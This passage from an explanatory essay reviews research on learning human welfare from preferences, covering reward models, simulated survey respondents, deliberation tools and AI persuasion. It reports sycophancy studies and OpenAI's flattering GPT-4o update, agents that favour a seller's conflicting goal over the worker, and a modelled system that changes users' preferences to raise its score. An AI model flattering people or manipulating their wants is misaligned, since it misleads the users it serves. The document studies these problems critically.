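Dropping "no change" from the ratings would put the bus back in first place, so the result depends partly on which options the developers ask about. Scoring options this way also gives people a reason to lie. If all 60 bus users claimed to prefer "no change" over the lane, the lane's average share of wins would fall to 40% and the bus would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts are known for this weakness.

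A different voting rule might fix the ranking in this example, but no rule could always find the option with the most welfare. Suppose the bus raised the welfare of each person who used it by only 2 and lowered everyone else's by 10. Everyone would give the same ratings as before, but the bus would now reduce total welfare by 280. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by average welfare from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it has. As with Ana and Ben, people can give identical rankings even when the options affect their welfare by different amounts.

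The same paper gives an invented example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and are slightly annoyed by information about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer American students pay for college. They give lower ratings to answers that mention it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Most users gain a little, but the students who needed the grant lose a great deal. Many real services also have a well-off majority and a minority who depend on one piece of information.

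Pooling does less damage when people differ only because of random errors. If the errors have the same distribution for every option, the reward model ranks options correctly by average welfare. Giving little weight to strong feelings can also be an advantage, since a system that gave them full weight might serve whoever had the most extreme preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to give each answer a range of scores, so that developers can see where raters probably disagree. They tested this on ratings from people who had judged either how helpful or how harmless an answer was. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. When they judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the figure fell to 13% for the better of two versions, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell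 only from 68% to 66%. The method suits cases where one kind of objection should count heavily. But in the city, it would count against the night bus because residents disagree about it, even though the bus produces the most welfare.

### Do people like answers that don't serve them?

Even if all raters had identical needs, their ratings would measure how much they liked an answer when they read it. Researchers often don't explain why that should stand for anything deeper. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences in their place. The sample probably exaggerates how common this is, because they found the papers by following citations to four works about learning from human feedback or preferences.

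Sycophancy, in which a system agrees with users or flatters them more than it should, is the clearest case of a gap between liking an answer and benefiting from it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the writer of every post to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

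Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined being in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with Reddit's verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had randomly given some of them a sycophantic version. On 7-point scales, the results were:

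| Effect of the sycophantic AI | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher for quality in both experiments. They also trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again. Training on those ratings would teach the chatbot to flatter.

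This is good evidence that flattery changes people's judgement, but it doesn't show that they ended up worse off. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions straight after one conversation, not whether they went on to apologise or how the friendship fared. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was in the wrong, and someone who always apologises first might benefit from hearing that she needn't this time.

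Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, came closer to measuring welfare. They studied 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Some discussed personal problems with an AI system in 12 sessions, and a control group had no sessions. The researchers randomly assigned each AI user to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version. People reported feeling better after talking to the sycophantic version than after talking to the others. But over the three weeks, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a small difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent no less time with other people, and the study found no difference in their emotional well-being.

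So the evidence of harm depends on what we think welfare is. Someone who counts satisfying relationships as part of a good life can point to a small loss. A hedonist would find no lasting loss of good feeling, at least within three weeks. The study also focused on topics where bad advice could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so that result is less certain than if it had been one of the study's main tests.

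In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. It seems reasonable to choose a companion this way, but the choice looks like a poor guide to the quality of the advice. The people who had used the systems for three weeks were a different group, so we don't know whether those who like flattery are also the ones it harms.

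Accuracy is easier to check than welfare. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to be "objective", two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed wrong answers, the objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Without this pressure, all four did about equally well.

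Next, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with each person using one version. On 5-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Adding flattery to the ordinary version didn't make people like it significantly more, perhaps because it already agreed with them so much. In a second study, 198 people used the versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between versions.

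Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so they can't say that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The policy questions had no correct answer. People may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its honesty, and a politer version might be rated highly for both. The researchers didn't measure anyone's welfare, and the email study provides no evidence that people were worse off for using the versions they liked better.

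OpenAI ran into the problem on a much larger scale. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. In small trials before the release, users seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to rely on the users' approval. It was worried about emotional dependence and risky behaviour but published no measurements of harm, so the episode is evidence that approval misled the company, but it doesn't show how much worse off users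 were.

### When an agent does the choosing

Choices and ratings at least come from the people whose welfare is in question, though that will be less true as people let AI agents choose their shifts or do their shopping. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, examine how this could affect income tax. Economists usually assume that workers choose their own hours. If Ana has chosen her hours well, working an hour more or less makes almost no difference to her welfare, because the pay for the last hour just makes up for the effort. So when a slightly higher tax leads her to work a little less, economists can ignore how the lost work affects her welfare and concentrate on the tax she pays and the revenue it raises.

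An agent that chooses a worker's hours might not choose the hours she would have chosen. Suppose two cleaners each work 40 hours a week for £12 an hour after tax. One uses an agent that also serves the company offering the shifts, and the last hour tires her so much that she would need at least £16 to find it worthwhile. The other has an agent that underestimates how much she wants to work, and she would do the last hour for as little as £9. If a tax rise leads both agents to cut an hour, the first cleaner gains £4 and the second loses £3, leaving aside the tax itself. The government sees the same earnings and the same response from both. Zhang and colleagues prove that entire economies can have identical incomes and identical responses to tax, while the same reform has different effects on welfare.

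They also tested five language models as agents in 4,500 runs. The models picked working hours for imaginary workers from a menu that showed income, fatigue, unmet needs and an overall score. When told to serve the worker, the models always chose the highest-scoring option. When the instructions included a conflicting goal, Claude still mostly chose that option, GLM mostly chose options with lower income, GPT-mini mostly chose options with higher income, and Qwen sometimes chose lower income and sometimes higher. The researchers wrote the conflicting goals, and no real workers took part, so the results show that agents can differ but don't show how commercial agents behave.

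A system that learns from shopping records would face the same difficulty. If the smoker lets an agent reorder his cigarettes every week, the records show him buying them every time. The standard choice model can fit that only if β or the benefit is infinite, although he might have skipped half of those weeks if he had to walk to the shop. The agent's choices are easier to audit than the smoker's own, because its provider could give an auditor its instructions and the record of what it did. These could show whether it was following his wishes, serving a seller's interests or repeating last week's order, much as Alice's calculations would show why she stayed in the game. Without them, an adviser would learn more by asking the smoker whether he still wants the cigarettes than from his shopping records.

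## Can simulated citizens replace asking people?

A council that wants opinions on dozens of versions of a road charge would need a long and expensive survey. Some researchers instead prompt a language model to answer such questions as a particular person would. They call the method silicon sampling, and each imitation is a simulated respondent.

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used a typical method in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*. They took 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and wrote a short description of each from 14 facts, such as age, religion, ethnicity, education and job. Then they told a model to answer the survey as that person. In the cheaper of two versions, making 60,360 simulated respondents took about 50 hours and cost about $300, or about half a cent each. Researchers can also start from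 a person's earlier answers. If Ana has already chosen between 20 pairs of transport policies, a model can use those choices to predict her next one.

An adviser could test every version of the charge on thousands of simulated residents and see who objects. Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, did something similar for Chicago and Houston. Language models voted on behalf of each city's communities on 27 packages that combined a bus fare, a sales tax and a fee for drivers. The winning packages broadly resembled those from a conventional travel model, although the simulated voters disliked taxes more.

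That agreement is weak evidence, because the simulated voters had seen the travel model's forecasts before voting. The travel model also estimates which package would serve travellers best, not how they would vote. Real voters may dislike taxes as much as the simulated ones did, but only their choices could show that.

### Adding predictions to a small sample

The most encouraging comparison with real choices comes from Brazil. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, describes a study he and two colleagues first published in 2024. During the 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies on a website. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) six language models on the choices and demographic details of half the volunteers,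 then used the models to predict the choices of the other half.

The best model was right 77% of the time, and the next three about 70%. The researchers also compared the models with a simple rule that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons, and they could also predict choices between two policies from the same candidate, which the rule doesn't cover.

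The researchers then tested whether predictions could make up for a small sample. They calculated each policy's win rate, the share of its pairings that it won. Win rates from a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained about 30% of the variation in the win rates from all 267. Adding the predicted choices of about 50 more people raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. Predictions improved the estimates more when they drew on some of a person's own choices as well as demographic details.

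The large gain for the smallest sample is plausible. Thirteen people make about 430 choices, so each policy comes up only about 13 times and its win rate is mostly noise. A model can presumably reduce the noise by using what people chose among similar policies. But the "population" here was the 267 volunteers, not all Brazilians. The measure of success also ignores how far apart the win rates are. If a model shrank every difference between policies to a tenth, the score could still be 100%. The models also predicted the choices of liberals and graduates better than those of conservatives and people without degrees, so a council that relied on them would judge some residents' preferences more accurately than others'.

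### Crowds that agree too much

Models that haven't learned from local people's choices do much worse. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) used real choices between policies by 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil. They gave language models each person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale, and the same 20 pairs of policies that person had seen.

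In Chile, the models picked the same policy as the person 51% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On a set of choices held back for testing, the models in the main experiment were right 53% to 61% of the time. Guessing that everyone would prefer the policy more popular among Chileans was right 68% of the time.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also placed everyone on a map, with people who made similar choices close together. The variance of the simulated respondents' positions was only 0.4% to 10.5% of that of real respondents. Because variance is based on squared distances, simulated people were typically 6% to 32% as far from the centre as real people.

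The choices also depended on how the prompts were written. Swapping the order of the two policies changed 12% to 31% of them. The original prompts gave a person's political position as a number without explaining the scale. When the researchers added that the lowest number meant "extreme left" and the highest "extreme right", between 21% and 28% of one model's choices changed. In Chile, the differences between the simulated left and right had tended to run in the wrong direction, with a correlation of −0.44 with the real differences. The labels raised the correlation to 0.41, but they also made the simulated Chileans even more alike, cutting their variance from 6.2% of the real figure to 1.6%. A researcher who checked only the correlation would have missed this loss of variance.

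Part of the uniformity may come from the lack of detail in the descriptions. A model given only age, sex and politics cannot distinguish between two left-wing women of 40, even if they disagree about buses. The models were also fairly small and available for anyone to download.

Lam and colleagues used 14 facts per person and GPT-5.4, a frontier model from March 2026, and still found too little disagreement among the simulated people. On average, the simulated Singaporeans' mean answers were about 0.4 standard deviations from those of real Singaporeans, which is close enough to be useful for some purposes. But the standard deviation of the simulated answers was only 23% to 24% of that of the real answers. For example, real Singaporeans gave benefits fraud an average of 2.5 on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10, while every simulated respondent gave it a 1.

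Homosexuality was the main exception, with simulated answers showing about two-thirds of the spread of real ones. Lam and colleagues think the model recognised it as a current moral dispute in Singapore. If they are right, simulated respondents disagree most realistically on subjects already known to be divisive, where a council needs them least.

### Describing opinion and acting it out

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) offer an explanation for the missing disagreement in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 attempts. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of attempts. Yet it correctly described the 70/30 split when asked to do so in a single answer.

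They found the same gap on 100 questions from American surveys by the Pew Research Center. They measured error as

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

where $p_i$ is the share of real people who gave answer $i$ and $q_i$ is the model's figure. If 60% of real people say yes and 40% say no, but every simulated person says yes, the error is 0.4. With 100 simulated respondents per question, the average error was 0.46. When the researchers instead asked the model once for its estimate of the whole distribution, the error was 0.22. Basing the simulated respondents on people who had actually answered each question didn't help.

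Such errors can reverse a majority. Suppose a city has equal numbers of drivers, bus passengers and cyclists, and that 90% of drivers and 45% of each of the other groups oppose the road charge. Overall, 60% of residents oppose it. If each simulated resident gives the most common answer in their group, all the drivers oppose the charge and everyone else supports it, so opposition falls to 33%, however many residents are simulated.

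Jang and colleagues reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36 by varying the order of the options and the wording of the prompts. They trace much of the problem to the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In one family of models, the error on simple tests rose at each stage of that training, from 0.24 to 0.44. Teaching a model to give the single best answer may therefore make it worse at imitating people who disagree with one another.

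A council that wants only the overall split would do better to ask a model to describe it than to simulate a crowd, but an error of 0.22 is still large. Pew's results are also public, so some may have been in the model's training data, whereas nobody has published a survey about a charge the council has just invented. Jang and colleagues warn against replacing real surveys with simulated ones when policy is at stake.

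### How models would spend the money

When a description of a resident includes little that is relevant to a question, the model's own leanings may shape its answer. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas, six times for each country. On average, the models gave pensions 15% in Spain and 14% in Germany, although European countries spend 40% to 45% of their social budgets on them. The models gave housing almost 9%, more than four times its actual share of about 2%. The researchers suggest that models reflect what people talk about more than what governments spend.

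That may be so, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The models had to fund education, justice and the environment, which the real figures leave out, so they had less for everything else. The prompts also mentioned housing problems in both countries. A model that split the budget evenly among the 12 areas would give each 8.3%, close to what housing got. Real budgets also aren't a standard of what is good for people, since they partly reflect pension promises that governments made decades ago.

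The differences between models are harder to explain, because all four received the same list. For Spain, Claude Sonnet 4 gave pensions 25.6% and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%. Claude's six answers for Spain were all between about 24% and 26%, so its higher figure wasn't chance. A council that asked only one of these models for a budget could mistake that model's leaning for expert opinion.

### Sending an agent to the meeting

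People can at least correct an agent that interviews them first. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 746 Americans. Each person took part in three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities for AI policy, such as ways to tackle deepfakes:

| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
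|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person debated with four AI agents playing other citizens | 7.6 |
| Agent as representative | An agent interviewed the person, then debated on their behalf | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviewed the person and wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

People rated the first two processes about equally fair, and both fairer than the third. Anthis and colleagues say that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, based on a separate questionnaire. On the scores in the table, agents closed only a little over half of the gap. Nobody in the study debated with other people. Participants split evenly when asked to compare having an agent with talking to other humans.

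Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented their opinions accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't have said themselves. But their ratings of the agents' accuracy explained almost none of their preference for direct discussion. Some missed having control. One wrote, "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion", and another felt that the other agents had "steamrolled" theirs. People also changed their own budgets slightly more when they took part directly, by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 when agents spoke for them.

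Representation by agents may also be unequal. In nearly 6,000 debates between agents representing simulated people, agents had more influence on the final budget if they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those using the other four models, and Mistral Large agents had less. If residents choose their own agents, those who know how to instruct one, or can pay for a better model, could get more of what they want. In an earlier trial with open-ended policies, the simulated people were so easily satisfied that every debate ended at the first opportunity, so Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets, partly to create real disagreement.

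### What a perfect simulation would leave open

If researchers solved all these problems and could predict every resident's answer to the council's survey, the council would learn exactly as much about residents' welfare from the simulation as from the survey. The simulated pensioner would oppose the charge because of the night cleaners, as the real one does. A driver who wrongly believes that the charge is £15 would object in the simulation too. The simulation would also have to reproduce any effect of question order on people's answers. Hedonists and defenders of the preference-satisfaction account would still disagree about how much the answers reveal about welfare.

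The designers could remove the errors by telling the simulated driver that the charge is £5. But they would then be predicting what he would say if he knew the price, rather than what he says now, and they could test that prediction only by telling real drivers the price and asking them. Making a simulated respondent more accurate is therefore a different aim from making its answers a better guide to welfare, and pursuing one can work against the other.

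### Can a prediction carry the authority of an answer?

Predictions can guide decisions when nobody can ask the person concerned. If Ana is unconscious in hospital, her doctors should ask her daughter what treatment Ana would want. Once Ana wakes up, they have to ask her, even if her daughter has been right every time. Similarly, an election still requires people to vote, even if a pollster can predict every result correctly. Answering or voting tells others what a person wants, and it is also how she takes part in the decision.

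Asking people can change what they think, as taking part did in Anthis and colleagues' study. A simulation could therefore produce the same result at lower cost only if it predicted what residents would say after conversations they never had. A resident can also reject the question, attach a condition to her answer or persuade her neighbours. A simulated resident might imitate all of this, but the council decides whether to run the simulation, what to include in the description and which model to use. If adding a label to a scale can change a fifth of the answers, whoever writes the prompt has a lot of power over the result.

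This objection is about control, so it applies less to an agent that a person has chosen. If Ana appoints an agent, reads what it plans to say and can overrule it, she has arguably given her own answer through it, much as a shareholder votes by proxy. The participants in Anthis and colleagues' study had less control, since the researchers assigned the agents and decided how they would behave. If the council builds a simulated Ana from census records without telling her, she has no control. The council could still use this simulation to find confusing questions or objections it had missed, because it can check both with real residents. But it couldn't claim that Ana had agreed to the charge, even if she would have said yes.

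## Can preferences be corrected before a system relies on them?

A council that asks the real Ana about the road charge may still get an answer based on a mistake. It could leave out answers it knows are mistaken, estimate what people would say if they knew more, or give people the facts and ask again. All three methods require someone to judge what counts as a mistake, and they differ mainly in who that is.

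### Leaving out mistaken choices

Fumagalli's defence of informed preferences cited a rule that Bernheim and Rangel proposed in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). Under this rule, one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when both are available. This must hold under every frame, where a frame is anything that affects her choice without changing what she gets, such as the heading on a form.

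Suppose Ben's employer offers him a parking space, £100 a month in cash or a bus pass. Some staff get a form headed "Your commute" and others get one headed "Your pay". Ben would choose as follows:

| Options on the form | "Your commute" | "Your pay" |
|---|---|---|
| Parking, cash, bus pass | Parking | Cash |
| Parking, cash | Parking | Cash |
| Parking, bus pass | Parking | Parking |
| Cash, bus pass | Cash | Cash |

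Ben never takes the bus pass when he could have something else, so the rule ranks it last. But he takes parking over cash on one form and cash over parking on the other, so the rule doesn't rank those two. The same can happen with a whole policy. If residents would pay £3 each for cleaner air when a survey question is put one way and £8 when it is put another, and the cleaner air costs £5 per resident, the council can't use the rule to decide whether to buy it.

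An analyst may still discard a choice that rests on a misunderstanding. If Ben thought the "Your commute" form was offering £100 once rather than every month, we can ignore his choice on that form, and the rule ranks cash above parking. If he understood both forms, both choices count and the rule ranks neither option above the other. The rule can also give a definite but wrong answer. It implies that a smoker who lights a cigarette at every opportunity is better off smoking, unless someone can show that he has misunderstood something.

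Correcting a person's errors may not leave a single preference between two options. *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), by Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, raises this objection to the idea of an "inner rational agent". A cafeteria customer might pick cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, he may still find whichever dish is in front of him more appealing, and he makes no mistake in reasoning if he acts on that feeling.

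This objection doesn't defeat Bernheim and Rangel's rule, because the rule doesn't depend on finding an error-free chooser. But it does apply to analysts who treat one of two conflicting choices as an error just because they conflict. Ben may be constructing his preference as he fills in the form, like the students who priced bets. One form makes him think about his journey and the other about his income, and he may never have decided how much each matters to him.

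### Estimating what informed people would want

Political scientists have tried to calculate informed opinion from ordinary surveys. Suppose half of a city's residents drive, and one in five people in each group knows the main facts about the road charge. Support for the charge looks like this:

| | Know the facts | Don't know the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 40% | 20% |
| Non-drivers | 60% | 50% |

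Actual support is 38%. It would be 50% if every uninformed driver thought like an informed driver, and every uninformed non-driver like an informed non-driver. Larry Bartels used a more elaborate version of this method in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), relying on interviewers' ratings to measure how well informed each voter was. Across six American presidential elections, he estimated that incumbents did almost 5 percentage points better, and Democrats almost 2 points better, than they would have with fully informed voters.

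The estimate's weak point is its assumption that uninformed drivers would think like informed ones if they learned the same facts. The informed drivers may have read about the charge because they already cared about clean air, in which case the 50% partly reflects that earlier concern rather than the effect of learning. Adjusting for education and income helps only with differences the survey measured. The council could check the estimate by giving the facts to a random sample of residents and comparing their answers with everyone else's, but that would make the estimate unnecessary.

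Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, suggested in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a very powerful AI system should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The system would estimate these wishes and act only where they agreed across people. He hoped this would stop its programmers from imposing their own values on everyone else.

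To carry out the calculation, a system would have to determine which facts matter to each person, how she would respond to them, and which of the resulting changes would be improvements. The order in which she learned the facts might matter too. Ana might dismiss the figures on cost if she had already heard about children with asthma, but never come to support the charge if she heard about the cost first. Errors also accumulate, so a system that predicts each step in someone's thinking correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets ten steps in a row right only about 35% of the time.

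We could test a single step by giving Ana a new fact and asking what she thinks, but nobody could test the whole calculation, because we may never be able to become the people we aspire to be. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and adds that choosing one set of preferences as the correct one already requires a value judgement. There is also a political problem, because nothing the real Ana said could disprove a system's claim that her extrapolated self supported the charge.

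### Letting people revise their own views

In September 2019 the organisers of America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters, chosen to represent the country, to Texas for a long weekend. The voters read briefing materials, discussed immigration, health care and three other issues in moderated small groups, and questioned experts from different sides. In this procedure, called deliberative polling, participants answer the same questions before and after the discussions. A control group that stayed at home also answered them twice.

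Many participants changed their minds. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. James Fishkin and colleagues concluded in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) that the weekend had brought the parties closer together on policy and made their supporters dislike each other less. The news is unlikely to explain these changes, because the study had a control group, but we can't tell how much came from the facts and how much from spending four days with friendly strangers.

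Fishkin and colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year later for *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024). Participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted, apparently because the weekend had made them more engaged in politics. These differences don't show that participants kept the policy views they had formed in Texas.

Such events are expensive and rarely involve more than a few hundred people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a cheaper procedure at Google DeepMind, using an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of about five people in the UK each discussed three questions in an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question, the procedure had four steps:

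1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system showed the group the drafts that came out ahead, and the group ranked those.
3. Each person criticised the winning statement in writing.
4. The system produced revised statements, and the group ranked them.

People preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who had some training and worked for a financial bonus, but they weren't professionals.

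Tessler and colleagues measured changes of view by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other. A 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average. Since one person switching sides in a group of five typically moves the score by 40, this is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated one another's opinions didn't converge, so the mediation seems to have caused the convergence.

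The researchers also ran the procedure over three weeks with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Agreement that the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. But the participants heard no experts and received no briefing, and the system didn't check facts. They learned only from each other, so the preferences they formed through discussion were not necessarily informed. The researchers measured views immediately before and after the sessions, so the results can't show whether the changes lasted.

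Critics also question the goal of maximising agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that this goal may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to reason their way to any conclusion, including continued disagreement. This is a real danger, because a vague enough statement can win everyone's approval. Tessler and colleagues found, however, that revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, although minorities made up 29% of the groups. They also say that a group can endorse a statement because it describes the disagreement fairly. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), explains that designers could give minorities still more weight by changing the rule that combines the predicted rankings. Choosing that rule is therefore a political decision, and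 residents should know who made it.

People may also be unwilling to take part in deliberation led by AI. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch described the same deliberative tasks to 1,850 Germans, sometimes with an AI system in charge and sometimes with a person. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), they report that people were less willing to take part when AI was in charge and expected a worse discussion. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points out that the participants weren't judging anything an AI system had written, so experience might change their minds. Even a popular mediator would need people to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) notes these demands and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for people, much like the agents that Anthis and colleagues tested.

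### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, ask people to revise the values behind their opinions on policy. In their method, moral graph elicitation, a chatbot interviews each person about how an AI system should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If the person replies with a slogan like "pro-choice", the chatbot asks about meaningful choices that person has made and what they paid attention to when choosing. It then writes a card describing the value behind those choices, such as helping someone find people with more life experience who can offer perspective.

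Participants next compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. One value counts as wiser than another if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, perhaps because the wiser value shows what was important about the other or balances it with something else. The comparisons form a network called the moral graph, in which the values people consider wisest rank highest.

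Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. They report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had labelled the women experts.

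This is encouraging evidence that people can recognise someone else's experience as relevant. But fairness ratings don't measure how much anyone's views changed or whether the changes lasted. The judgement that a value is wiser is also a stated preference, and it depends on cards a language model wrote. A participant may approve of a card because it expresses what she has always cared about, or because it puts an attractive idea into words for her. Participants said they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them afterwards, which fits both explanations.

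### When a system can change what people want

A system that helps people revise their preferences can also change those preferences to serve its own objective. Carroll and colleagues study this with a mathematical model in which a person has different "cognitive states". A state includes the person's beliefs, emotions and preferences, and each state has its own way of scoring the system's actions. Those actions can move the person from one state to another.

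In their simplest example, Bob starts in a natural state and strongly dislikes conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He scores being shown them at −100 in his natural state and +100 once he has changed. If we score doing nothing at 0, three rounds add up as follows:

| Whose judgement counts | System always shows conspiracy theories | System never shows them |
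|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |

A developer who trained the system to maximise Bob's final satisfaction would be training it to convert him, even if nobody intended it. An AI adviser scored on how satisfied residents are with transport in two years' time could raise its score by getting the council to improve the buses, or by persuading residents that slow buses are fine. If persuasion is easier, training will favour persuasion. Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create, so the choices people then make are not independent evidence of what is good for them.

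Relying on Bob's initial judgement avoids the problem here, but it has drawbacks. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded his preferences, the system would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to have doubts. Relying on initial preferences can also make people miserable. In another example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition keeps pushing him to pursue it even after he finds that he hates the life it leads to.

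Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious fault in each. The safest objective allows only actions that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, the system would do nothing. The examples are deliberately simple, involve no real people, and assume that the system knows how people's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues point out that this assumption strengthens their argument, because the problem remains even when the system knows everything about Bob's preferences.

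We also can't tell from the numbers that what happened to Bob was bad. Suppose the system offered swimming lessons to a man who is afraid of water, and he hated the first lesson but loved the rest. His table would be the same as Bob's, yet most of us would welcome that influence. The difference must lie in something the model leaves out, such as how the system changed each man's mind or whether he has good reasons for his new view.

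### How persuasive are AI systems now?

The best evidence comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments with 6,923 people, they compared AI systems with human persuaders. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics, the conversations moved people towards the persuader's side by these amounts:

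| Persuader | Average change (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for talking to a professional canvasser.

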